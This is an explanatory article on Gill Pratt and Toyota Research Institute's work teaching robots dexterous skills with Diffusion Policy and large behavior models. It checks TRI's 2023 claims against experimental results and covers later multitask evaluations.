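# Gill Pratt and Toyota Research Institute's Large Behavior Models for Robots

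## Pratt's aims and the September 2023 announcement

Gill Pratt is a roboticist who has led Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's research company in the United States, since January 2016. In September 2023 he and TRI announced a fast way to teach robots dexterous skills such as pouring liquids and flipping pancakes. A person operates the robot to perform the task a few dozen times, and its software learns to copy it. The software uses Diffusion Policy, which adapts the method behind AI image generators to robot movement. TRI called this a step towards "large behavior models" (LBMs), each of which would be a single learned program for many physical tasks, as a large language model is for many language tasks.

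Pratt took his doctorate at MIT in 1990 and later directed its Leg Lab, according to Toyota's *Dr. Gill Pratt*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1990s, remembers the Leg Lab as a group working on walking and running robots. At MIT, Pratt and Matthew Williamson proposed the series elastic actuator, which puts a spring between a motor and its load, where engineers had traditionally made the connection as stiff as possible. The force on the load then equals the stretch of the spring times its stiffness, so a controller can set the force by setting a position, which is much easier to do accurately through gears. The spring also absorbs shocks and makes the robot less likely to damage whatever it touches, but the robot can't change its force as quickly.

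From 2010 to 2015 Pratt managed programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency, where he designed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots. DARPA announced it in 2012, and it produced Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, as *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026) recounts. Valkyrie, another humanoid in the contest, had series elastic actuators. By Pratt's own account, the contest was half about autonomy and half about remote control. TRI later used remote control to produce training data, which came from a person steering the robot.

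In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015), who was leaving DARPA, compared the state of robotics to the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, which one theory attributes to the evolution of vision. He thought two technologies could set off a similar explosion in robotics: deep learning, and "cloud robotics", in which robots pool what they learn over a network. In passages quoted by Kling in *A Robot Cambrian Explosion*, Pratt reasoned that people communicate at around 10 bits per second and robots at over a billion, so whatever one robot learns could reach all the others almost at once, while each human being needs decades of schooling. He gave no date for the explosion. Schmoller (2015), in *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead*, lists the eight trends Pratt relied on, most of them exponential growth in computing, storage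 and networks. Pratt assumed that robots would have something worth sharing, and TRI spent the following years working on that part.

### What Pratt wants robots for

Pratt's stated aim has stayed much the same since he joined Toyota. At an MIT conference in March 2017 he said he wanted to move "from mobility on the road to mobility in the home", starting with robots that help healthy older people clear up after a meal or put away groceries. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Toyota Drives AI Into the Home* (2017) reports his forecast that these robots could be available within five years. He expected robots for the infirm to take about fifteen, because they have to touch people and so have far less room for error. The first forecast was too optimistic. In September 2023, eighteen months after the five years had passed, TRI was still describing robots that would "one day" support people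 in everyday situations.

Toyota Research Institute (2020) cited a United Nations projection that more than 1.5 billion people will be 65 or older by 2050, and argued that robots could help them stay in their own homes. Pratt tied this to *ikigai*, the Japanese idea that a life should have meaning and purpose, and said TRI wanted to amplify human ability instead of replacing it. TRI's researchers had also visited older people at home in Japan and found that many loved cooking even as it became more strenuous. They concluded that a fully automatic cooking robot might help these people physically but take away something they valued.

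Pratt has since carried this further with what he calls "care-receiving robots", which older people would teach, so that they feel useful. The idea depends on teaching being easy for someone with no engineering background, which makes the speed claims of 2023 more than a matter of laboratory convenience. (The teachers in 2023, though, were researchers at purpose-built controls.)

The phrase "amplifying people rather than replacing them" is ambiguous, because a robot that clears the table unaided does replace somebody's labor. Pratt's answer in 2017 was that care workers were already scarce, that the work was arduous and badly paid, and that he had "no belief at all" in a coming surplus of labor. He had been less sure two years earlier, when he warned in an article quoted in Discover's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* that the robotics boom "looms as a disruptive economic force".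 The phrase is best read as a statement about which jobs TRI chooses to work on, since the same learned skill could assist a worker or take over the worker's job.

### Programming robots before 2023

Homes are much harder for robots to work in than factories. In a factory, engineers can fix where every part sits and program the robot's motions to match. Every home has different objects in different places, and those objects keep getting moved. An article on cloud robotics in Communications of the ACM noted that writing code for one specific robot task could take months.

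The conventional program for picking up a mug estimates where the mug is, plans a path for the arm and then closes the gripper. This works because a mug is rigid, so three numbers for its position and three for its orientation fully describe how it is placed. A crumpled towel can't be described so briefly, because it can fold in countless ways and changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. Liquids and dough cause the same problem, and engineers had no good way to specify in advance what the robot should do in each case.

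TRI had partly moved away from hand-written programs before 2023. In 2019, its *TRI Teaching Robots to Help People in their Homes* described a system in which a person in virtual reality saw through the robot's sensors, picked behaviors from a given set, and marked up the scene, for instance by drawing the line around which a cabinet door turns. The robot needed only one demonstration to learn a task, and it completed fairly complex household tasks about 85% of the time. Each task chained together about 45 behaviors, so each behavior had to succeed or fail recoverably 99.6% of the time. But the taught tasks did not carry over to other robots or situations.

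TRI called this a middle ground. The more radical option was to have a neural network turn camera images directly into motor commands, with no ready-made behaviors in between, but TRI held back because that took a great deal of data from the robot doing the task. Pratt described the same obstacle to the news site TechCrunch in 2023, in remarks that Toyota Research Institute's *TRI is developing a new method to teach robots overnight* reproduces. He said machine learning used to need millions of training cases, and a physical machine "will break down before you get to 10,000", but "now it seems that we need dozens."

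Beating eggs, one of the tasks TRI taught its robots, can illustrate four terms needed to follow what changed. Teleoperation is when a person uses a set of controls to move the robot's arms and beat the eggs. A demonstration is the recording of one such attempt, including what the robot's cameras and touch sensors picked up and how its arms moved. The policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Behavior cloning means training the policy to copy the demonstrations. Given the images and touch readings from some moment in a recording, the policy should output roughly the movement the person made at that moment.

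Behavior cloning has no separate measure of whether a task was done well, so much depends on the operator who demonstrates it. TRI's controls push back on the operator's hands when the robot meets resistance. Crowe (2023), in *How TRI is using Generative AI to teach robots*, reports a small test in which an operator tried to beat eggs ten times with this force feedback and succeeded every time, then failed every time without it. The test measured the operator's performance rather than a trained policy's, but a policy would have had nothing to copy without successful demonstrations.

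Some press coverage made the process sound more elaborate. An article reproduced in Columbia Engineering's *Toyota upends robot learning* describes the robot building its own model of success and failure, then running thousands of simulations to find what works. TRI's announcement describes no such step. It credits Drake, TRI's simulation software, as a tool for developing and testing the system, but the robot learns the skill from the demonstrations.

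### The announcement, claim by claim

TRI made the announcement on 19 September 2023 in a press release, Toyota Research Institute's *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer* (2023). It contains several claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

- TRI had taught robots more than 60 "difficult, dexterous skills". The release gives no success rate for any of them, so "taught" could cover anything from a skill that nearly always works to one that worked on camera.
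- It had done so "without writing a single line of new code", only by supplying new data. This is a claim about the cost of adding one more skill. The underlying system still contained a lot of engineering, including custom two-armed robots and control software that keeps them from hitting themselves or their surroundings.
- A new behavior needed "dozens of demonstrations". Freethink's *Why Toyota is building a "kindergarten for robots"* gives a wider range, from a few dozen to hundreds, which usually took the operator an hour or two.
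- TRI would reach hundreds of skills by the end of 2023 (Freethink has 200) and 1,000 by the end of 2024. These have a number and a date, which makes them the easiest to check, except that TRI did not define what counts as one skill. Is flipping a pancake with a different spatula a second one?
- All this was a step towards LBMs. It is hard to see what could refute that, since almost any progress would count as a step.

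TRI had developed Diffusion Policy with Shuran Song's group at Columbia University, and the researchers had already presented it at a robotics conference that year. The new information in the announcement was how many skills TRI had taught robots with the method and how many more it planned to teach.

The release quotes only two sentences from Pratt. One is about amplifying people, and the other calls the technique "both very efficient" and a source of "very high performing behaviors". The word "breakthrough", the count of 60, the line about code and the targets all come from the release's unsigned text. Russ Tedrake, TRI's vice president of robotics research and an MIT professor, made the more technical case. He called the tasks "simply amazing", said that a year earlier he would not have predicted such dexterity, and singled out "the rate and reliability with which we can add new skills".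 He also explained that cloth and liquids had become feasible because the policy works directly from camera images and touch, so nobody has to describe the materials to it. The release gave no numbers to support "reliability" and "high performing", the claims that most needed them.

The best-known version of the claim is that a robot can learn a skill in an afternoon. Toyota Research Institute used the words "in as little as an afternoon" on its website to introduce an article in The Verge, but the release does not include this version. The idea most likely comes from a remark by Ben Burchfiel, TRI's manager of dexterous manipulation, who told reporters that it was common to "teach a robot in the afternoon, let it learn overnight" and find the new behavior working the next morning. The afternoon covers only the human part of the work. The computer then needs several more hours, which the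 short version leaves out, but the whole cycle still takes less than a day, compared with months of coding.

The skill a robot has learned by the next morning is narrow. Crowe quotes TRI as saying on the day of the announcement that "when we teach a robot a new skill, it is brittle". Robots usually failed because the camera view or background had changed, because they met extra clutter or objects that had not been in the training data, or because they made a mistake that no demonstration had shown how to recover from. Demonstrations from a teacher who never makes mistakes can therefore be less useful. As an example of the clutter problem, Freethink describes a robot that could reliably empty a cup of ice into a clear sink, like the one in its demonstrations, but could struggle when the sink had things in it.

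Pratt told The Economist, in a remark quoted in Toyota Research Institute's *Robots can learn new actions faster thanks to AI techniques*, that a robot with the confidence to work in a kitchen will also have it in a factory or a person's home. A policy that has trouble moving from one sink to a messier one gives little support for that claim. Pratt's remark makes more sense as a prediction about LBMs, which TRI did not yet have.

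### The analogy with language models

A large language model trains on an enormous body of text, and can handle requests nobody prepared it for because that text is so varied. TRI hoped that a robot policy trained on demonstrations of enough different tasks might similarly learn what the tasks have in common, such as how objects slip or how hard to grip, and then need less teaching for the next task, or none. Tedrake told Freethink that he expected the next breakthrough when robots had enough skills to "generalize, performing a new skill that they've never been taught".

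By that standard, the 60 skills were raw material for an LBM. A robot can learn many skills, each from its own demonstrations, without any of them making the next one easier to learn. TRI was careful to describe LBMs as still to come, calling them "the next big milestone".

The analogy was weakest on data. When researchers began training large language models, people had already been putting text on the internet for decades. Nobody had been uploading records of a robot's camera images, the touch readings from its grippers and the arm movements that followed, so someone has to make each recording on a physical robot in real time.

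By Freethink's figures, teaching 1,000 skills at an hour or two each would take roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the controls, or up to about one full-time working year for one person, not counting setup, failed sessions and testing. The target therefore looks quite achievable for a company of Toyota's size. The resulting dataset would still be small, at somewhere between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand recordings, whereas language models train on billions of words or more.

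Robot data is also harder to share between machines than text. Any computer can read the same sentence, but a recording of arm movements is specific to the arms, grippers and cameras used to make it. In 2015, Pratt pictured every robot sharing what it learned with every other, with network speed as the great advantage. Demonstrations like TRI's are easy to send, but a robot with a different body may be unable to use them.

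## How Diffusion Policy teaches a robot a skill

Diffusion Policy is a form of behavior cloning. The policy starts from random numbers and corrects them in small steps until they form a short stretch of movement like those in the demonstrations. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Diffusion Policy* and test it on 15 tasks, some in simulation and some on real robots.

### Recording the demonstrations

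A teacher steers the robot through the task. Ten times a second, the software stores the camera images, the gripper's position and the position the teacher is sending it to. For one-arm tasks, the teacher could use a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that slides and twists in every direction. Steering two arms with two SpaceMouses was too hard, so the researchers switched to virtual-reality controllers for folding a shirt and unrolling a mat, and to controls with force feedback for using an egg beater. In the operator's ten failed attempts without that feedback, the robot pulled the crank handle off the beater five times, lost hold of the handle three times and hit its torque limit twice.

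The policies in the paper had no touch input, so only the teacher felt the forces. Toyota Research Institute, however, wrote in its announcement that the new skills used touch sensing as well as cameras. For the two-armed tasks, the policies received images from four cameras and the position, angle and opening of each gripper. From these inputs, the policy had to learn which position, angle and opening the teacher would ask for next.

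### Why copying the average fails

The simplest way to do this is to train a network to output one action for each observation and penalize it by the squared distance between its action and the teacher's. This works if teachers always take the same action in the same situation, but their actions vary.

Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and its goal. Half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of the cup (−10) and half pass 10 cm to the right (+10). A network that outputs −10 is right half the time and 20 cm off the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A network that outputs 0 is always 10 cm off, so its average squared error is 100. Training therefore favors 0, and the arm drives into the cup, even though no teacher did this. Roboticists call such data multimodal because the good actions form separate clusters.

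### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion Policy avoids the problem by learning to clean up noisy actions. Each training step goes like this:

1. The software picks a random moment $t$ in the demonstrations. It takes the latest observations, $O_t$, and the sequence of actions the teacher took around then, $A_t^0$.
2. It picks a random noise level $k$ between 1 and 100, draws random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of the size that goes with that level, and adds the noise to the actions.
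3. A neural network receives the noisy actions, the observations and $k$, and predicts what the noise was.

The training loss is the network's error at this guessing game:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varepsilon^k,\; \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\, A_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\, k)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ is its adjustable weights, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the real and predicted noise.

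When the robot performs the task there is no teacher's action to start from. The policy draws a sequence of pure random noise, $A_t^K$, where $K$ is the highest noise level, and then repeats this update until $k$ reaches zero:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

$A_t^k$ is the action sequence with $k$ steps of cleaning left. $\gamma$ sets how much of the predicted noise each step removes. $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ is a small amount of fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the identity matrix $I$ means that the noise is drawn independently for each number in the sequence. Setting $\alpha$ slightly below 1 shrinks the result a little, which makes the process more stable. $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ all change with $k$ on a fixed schedule.

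The loss is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the clean actions that could have produced the noisy action it is given. When the noise is small, a noisy action near +10 can only have come from a demonstration that went right, so the demonstrations that went left no longer pull the average towards the cup.

For the cup, one can work out the ideal network by hand. If $x$ is the noisy position and $s$ the typical size of the noise, both in centimeters, the best estimate of the clean position is $10\tanh(10x/s^2)$. The table below follows one random start, $x = 6$, through four steps. It uses a simpler update from Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), that adds no fresh noise. Each step moves $x$ towards the estimate, in proportion to how much the noise level falls.

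| Noise size | Position before the step | Estimate of the clean position | Position after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a lot of noise, the estimate stays near the middle because the noisy value could have come from either side. By the third step, the estimate has settled on the right. A start at −6 would give the same numbers with opposite signs and end at −10, so about half of all random starts go each way and very few end near the cup.

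Implicit Behavior Cloning (IBC), an earlier method, can also represent several good answers. It trains a network to give every action $a$ an "energy" $E(a)$, with low energy for likely actions. The probability of an action is then $e^{-E(a)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible action. Nobody can compute that sum for a real robot, so IBC estimates it from sampled wrong actions, and the inaccuracy makes training unstable. As a result, researchers may have to try many saved versions of a policy on the robot to find one that works. Diffusion Policy doesn't need $Z$. It learns only the slope of the log-probability, which shows how to adjust an action to make it more likely, and $Z$ doesn't affect this slope because it is the same for every action.

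### Predicting a sequence of actions

In most of the experiments, the policy took the last two observations as input, predicted 16 actions and carried out eight before predicting again. At ten actions a second, that is 1.6 seconds of predicted movement, of which the robot carried out about 0.8.

Planning ahead keeps the robot from switching back and forth between options. If a policy chose left or right separately at each of eight steps, with even odds, all eight choices would agree only once in 128 tries. A real policy would do better, because the odds would shift as the arm moved to one side. Choosing the whole sequence at once commits the robot to one side. Planning ahead also helps with pauses. A teacher filling a ladle with sauce holds still for a while, and a policy that predicts one action at a time can learn from this to stay still whenever it is already still.

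Carrying out the whole sequence would make the robot slow to react if something moved. Chi and colleagues tried different lengths and found that eight steps worked best for most tasks.

Repeated denoising also takes time. The simulated tests used all 100 steps, but on real robots a faster sampler cut this to 10 to 16. At 10 steps, the policy needed about a tenth of a second on a gaming graphics card. The network also processes the images only once per prediction and reuses the result at every step.

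Chi and colleagues use a simple linear example to examine whether predicting ahead requires the policy to understand what its actions will do. The state of the world follows $s_{t+1} = F s_t + G a_t$ plus noise, where $F$ describes how the state changes by itself and $G$ describes the effect of actions. The teacher always acts by the rule $a_t = -K s_t$, where $K$ is now the teacher's fixed response to the state. The correct prediction of the action $n$ steps ahead is $-K(F - GK)^n s_t$, so the policy has to learn $F - GK$, which describes how the world moves while the teacher is in control. It doesn't have to learn what would happen if the robot did something else, a limitation close to Pratt's later complaint that the method only reacts.

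### The experiments of 2023

The simulated tasks included lifting a cube, hanging up a tool, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target and operating a toy kitchen. Diffusion Policy's three main rivals were IBC, LSTM-GMM and Behavior Transformer (BET). LSTM-GMM is a network with a memory that outputs a blend of several bell curves, and BET sorts the teacher's actions into clusters and picks among them. When the robot could go around the T-shaped block on either side, Diffusion Policy used both sides about equally and kept to one side within each rollout. LSTM-GMM and IBC favored one side, and BET did not keep to either.

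Chi and colleagues report that Diffusion Policy achieved an average improvement of 46.9% over the best rival's score on each task. This is a relative figure, not percentage points, so going from 31% to 87% on one version of the tool task counts as a gain of about 180%, and going from 96% to 100% on lifting counts as 4%. A few hard tasks therefore contribute much of the average.

Diffusion Policy won on every task only if you count the better of its two versions each time, as the researchers did. The versions used different network designs, and on one block-pushing test, one got both blocks to their targets 94% of the time and the other only 11%, against 71% for BET. Someone choosing a design for a new task wouldn't know in advance which would do better. The researchers also disclose a bug that made part of the evaluation use 22 starting positions instead of 50, though it affected all the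 methods alike. The overall result still holds, because the better version's lead on the harder tasks is large.

The real-robot tests are closer to what TRI announced. They mostly used 20 rollouts per task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Diffusion Policy's success rate | Best rival's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 136 | 95% | 20% |
| Turn a mug upside down, handle to the left | 250 | 90% | 0% |
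| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 50 | 79% | 0% |
| Spread the sauce | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Use an egg beater (two arms) | 210 | 55% | No rival tested |
| Unroll a mat (two arms) | 162 | 75% | No rival tested |
| Fold a shirt (two arms) | 284 | 75% | No rival tested |

The rival methods that scored zero failed in specific ways. In the sauce-pouring task, LSTM-GMM scooped up the sauce and then failed to lift the ladle in 15 of 20 rollouts. In the spreading task, it lifted the spoon immediately in every rollout, without touching the sauce. The researchers tested more than one rival on a real robot only in the T-shaped block task, and they trained LSTM-GMM on just part of the data for the mug task.

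Diffusion Policy could also recover from some disturbances. When a researcher moved the block after it was in place, while the gripper was heading to its resting place, the robot turned back and corrected the block's position, although no teacher had demonstrated this. This was a separate trial that didn't count toward the success rates, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

The two-armed tasks had the worst results. With the egg beater, the robot failed when it missed the crank handle, lost its grip or faced a starting position unlike those in the demonstrations. With the mat, it sometimes missed its first grasp and then repeated the same failed motion, and with the shirt, it sometimes kept adjusting it without stopping. The success rates are also uncertain, since 15 successes in 20 rollouts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

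Only the sauce tasks needed as few as the "dozens of demonstrations" in TRI's press release. The rest took between 136 and 284, so the upper end of Freethink's range, hundreds, describes the two-armed work better. Training on the T-shaped block took 12 hours, which fits the claim about learning overnight. But on the two-armed tasks for which the researchers published results, the robot succeeded in three-quarters of attempts, or about half with the egg beater, which is well short of "very high performing".

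### Who first applied diffusion to behavior?

In an IEEE Spectrum interview of 2 April 2026, excerpted in *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids*, Pratt said the breakthrough came when "we" saw that diffusion could be applied to behavior. TRI has a good claim to part of the credit. Tedrake recalls that Diffusion Policy began as Cheng Chi's summer internship project at TRI and grew into a collaboration with Shuran Song. But the version that Chi, Feng and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2023 has three authors from Columbia, three from TRI and one, Yilun Du, from MIT.

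Others also had the general idea before the Diffusion Policy team. In May 2022, Janner, Du and colleagues presented Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Diffuser starts from noise and refines it into a whole plan of actions and the situations they should lead to. A separate score of the plan's quality can steer the refinement. Diffuser then carries out the first action and plans again. Du also worked on Diffusion Policy, and Tedrake names Diffuser as its particular inspiration.

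*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) appeared three months after Diffuser and used a diffusion model as the policy itself, trained to favor actions with high expected reward. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research came even closer to Diffusion Policy. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, they used diffusion to copy human behavior directly from observations, in a simulated robot task and a video game. Their paper appeared in January 2023, two months before the Diffusion Policy paper, and Chi and colleagues describe it as concurrent work.

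The Columbia, TRI and MIT team added a version that worked on real robots from camera images, with the engineering to make it fast enough. Unlike Diffuser, it takes the images as given and predicts only actions, which saves the computation needed to predict future situations. Pratt's account is fair if "we" means that team and "behavior" means dexterous work by physical robots.

### Does every robot now use it?

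Pratt also said that every robot demonstration since then uses some form of the method, though whether this is true depends partly on what counts as a form of it.

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that usually needs fewer steps to generate an action. Training blends an action $a$ with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $\tau\varepsilon + (1-\tau)a$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all action) to 1 (all noise). The network learns to predict the direction from the action to the noise, $\varepsilon - a$ (*Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). To act, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction backwards. The model in *$\pi_0$* (2024) generates its actions this way.

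Some models produce actions as tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, instead of by removing noise. Google's RT-2, released in July 2023, is the best-known early example. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how RT-2 takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a string of whole numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The robot moves a few inches, takes a new picture and repeats the process. RT-2 divides each coordinate into 256 bins and predicts which bin comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Token models can handle the cup too, because they can give the left-hand bin and the right-hand bin a 50% chance each. Tedrake worries that they treat the bins as unrelated symbols and throw away the fact that 0.1 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.5.

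Some models after RT-2 still used action tokens. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a version of $\pi_0$ that uses compressed action tokens matches the flow-matching original with less training compute, although generating long sequences one token at a time can be slow. The model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains with both tokens and flow matching. A third approach, Action Chunking Transformers, also predicts sequences of actions but uses a different kind of generative model. Tedrake ranks it alongside Diffusion Policy as a turning point of 2023.

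So Pratt is wrong to say "every", but his claim about the general direction is better supported. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes a shift from tokens in early robot models built on language models to diffusion or flow matching in more recent ones.

### What the collision safeguards cover

None of these ways of generating actions prevents the policy from choosing a dangerous action. The collision safeguards that Toyota Research Institute described in 2023 sit outside the policy, in a layer of conventional control software. The policy outputs where the grippers should go ten times a second. About a thousand times a second, the controller calculates the joint movements that come closest to this while keeping the two arms from hitting each other or the table, the grippers inside a safe region, and every joint within its limits. These safeguards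 were especially important for folding shirts, where the grippers come very close together.

Collision avoidance was active when the trained policy controlled the robot, but not when a person was teaching it to use the egg beater, because Chi and colleagues had not yet enabled it for teaching with force feedback when they wrote their paper.

A bigger limitation is that the controller has no information about the task. The rules listed in the paper cover the arms and the table, but not a cup. A policy that averages its demonstrations could knock the cup over without breaking any of these rules, and a robot could also pour sauce beside the pizza without breaking them. Diffusion Policy makes the averaging mistake less likely, but it also copies the mistakes in its demonstrations. If one teacher in ten knocks the cup over, we should expect the policy to do so about as often. The controller can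 also cause problems for the policy, because an arm that it stops short of where the policy sent it may end up in a position that no demonstration covers. In the sauce experiments, a human operator stood by to end any rollout that looked unsafe.

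## One model for many tasks: the tests of 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 experiments, each task had its own policy, so a robot needed two policies to spread sauce and fold shirts. A large behavior model (LBM) uses one policy for many tasks. It also takes a written instruction as input, because a camera image of a kiwi, a mug and a coaster doesn't show which one the robot should move.

Pratt claims that each task added to an LBM helps with the others, so the next one takes fewer demonstrations. He also came up with the name, as Tedrake recalls in Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026). Tedrake uses the name for any model that takes in sequences of images and outputs actions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as Google's RT-2, are one type of LBM. Their developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further to control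 a robot. LBM developers can also start with a model that generates video, or train most of the network on robot data alone.

### How TRI tested the claim

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training on other tasks helps. The LBM took its image and text encoders from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and learned the rest from robot data. Like Diffusion Policy, it removed noise from 16 actions at a time.

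They pretrained it on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. TRI had collected 545 of those hours, across 532 tasks, mostly by teleoperating real robots. The other 1,150 hours came from public recordings of other laboratories' robots, but these supplied less than a quarter of the training examples because the software drew more heavily on TRI's own data.

The researchers then finetuned the LBM on one task at a time and compared it with a single-task baseline. The baseline used the same network design and the same demonstrations of that task but was trained from scratch, so any consistent difference should come from the pretraining.

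On the real robots, a tester set out the objects and ran each policy once, in random order and without knowing which was which. Between runs, the tester put the objects back by matching the live camera image to a stored picture. Each policy got 50 rollouts per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked the scores for about a quarter of the real rollouts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

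The researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart. The rates are therefore useful for comparing policies, but are little help in predicting how well a robot would do ordinary housework.

### Why the number of rollouts matters

For a policy that succeeds in exactly half its rollouts, the table shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from 50%, using 95% ranges.

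| Rollouts | Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 43% to 57% |

The range narrows with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. Comparing two policies is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. For two policies that each succeed about half the time, the gap has to be roughly

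$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, where $n$ is the number of rollouts for each. This works out at 31 percentage points for 20 rollouts, 20 points for 50 and 10 points for 200. Diffusion Policy's leads on real robots in 2023 were at least 75 points, which is far too large to be luck. Most of the effects of pretraining are much smaller, and Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few rollouts.

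Even their own statistics don't account for the randomness in training, which could make a second run on the same data produce a better or worse policy.

### What pretraining improved

When the researchers pooled the tasks, the finetuned LBM beat the baselines, both on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones. Results for individual tasks were more mixed. The table counts the comparisons in which the finetuned LBM's success rate was higher by a statistically significant margin.

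| Tasks | Normal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, real robots | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, real robots | 2 of 5 | Not reported |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Among the tasks in the pretraining data, the finetuned LBM matched or beat the baseline on all 3 real ones and 15 of the 16 simulated ones. "Matched" means only that the test did not detect a difference, so the LBM could still have been slightly better or worse. This was the result for 12 of the simulated tasks in normal conditions.

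The increase from 3 to 10 under distribution shift is the strongest result for LBMs. In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, the camera positions, and the colors and textures of surfaces. Both kinds of policy did worse on most tasks, but the LBM held up better. Pretraining therefore helped with one cause of the brittleness that TRI had admitted in 2023.

The long real-world tasks were clearing a kitchen counter, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, cleaning a litter box, setting a breakfast table and slicing an apple. For the apple, the robot had to core it, unsheathe a knife, cut the apple up, wipe the knife and put it away, which could take three minutes. Success was rare on some of these tasks, so the researchers also measured the share of steps that the robot completed. By that measure, the finetuned LBM was clearly better on four of the five real tasks and four of the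 five long simulated ones. (A robot that does most of the steps may still leave a person with a half-cut apple.)

These tasks were new to the pretrained LBM, but the researchers finetuned it on 229 to 533 demonstrations of each. This falls far short of Tedrake's hope in 2023 that robots would perform skills nobody had taught them.

### How much data it saved

Barreiros and colleagues estimate that an LBM needs three to five times less task-specific data than a policy trained from scratch. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported the upper end of this range, "up to 80 percent less data". On the long simulated tasks, the LBM matched the baselines with less than 30% of the demonstrations.

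In the breakfast-table task, an LBM finetuned on 15% of the demonstrations, about 34 of them, completed more steps than a baseline trained on all 229. But the baseline was weak, since it never set the whole table in 50 rollouts.

TRI had collected 64,262 demonstrations for pretraining. If pretraining saved about 195 demonstrations on each new task, as it did on the breakfast table, it would take some 330 tasks to save that many. Pretraining makes sense for someone who wants a robot to do a great many tasks, or who can reuse demonstrations collected for another purpose. For one task in one factory, it may be cheaper to record more demonstrations.

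To see whether more pretraining data helps, the researchers pretrained LBMs on a quarter of TRI's tasks, on half, on all of them, and on all of them plus the outside recordings. They finetuned each LBM on 15% of the demonstrations for the five long simulated tasks. Results improved with each larger collection, with no sudden jumps.

This is the most direct support for Pratt's claim, but it concerns the average over tasks and doesn't show that every task helps every other. Using half the tasks also meant using fewer demonstrations, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more varied tasks from that of more data.

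### Where the LBM did no better, or worse

Without finetuning, the LBM had no overall advantage. In simulation, its pooled results were statistically indistinguishable from the baselines'. On real robots, it did worse than the baselines in normal conditions and at an unfamiliar robot station, and about the same when the objects were new. The LBM did learn many tasks in one network, which no baseline could do, but it was not yet comparable to large language models, which can handle many requests without finetuning.

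The success rates for two of the tasks show how uneven the results were:

| Task | Tested on | Baseline | LBM without finetuning | Finetuned LBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the center of the table | Real robot | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Put a kiwi in the center of the table | Simulation | 13.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Turn a mug right side up | Real robot | 84% | 56% | 88% |
| Turn a mug right side up | Simulation | 37.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% |

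Part of the gap between real and simulated results came from the time limit. Simulated rollouts stopped at a fixed time, while human testers let a robot continue if it was still making progress, even if it had started with the wrong task. Under the simulation's limit, the finetuned LBM's real success rate would have fallen to 50% for the mug, close to the simulated result. For the kiwi it would still have been 70%, against 9% in simulation, and the researchers could not fully explain that gap.

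The finetuned LBM had its worst result on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts, against 68.5% for the baseline. In 89 of the 200 rollouts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

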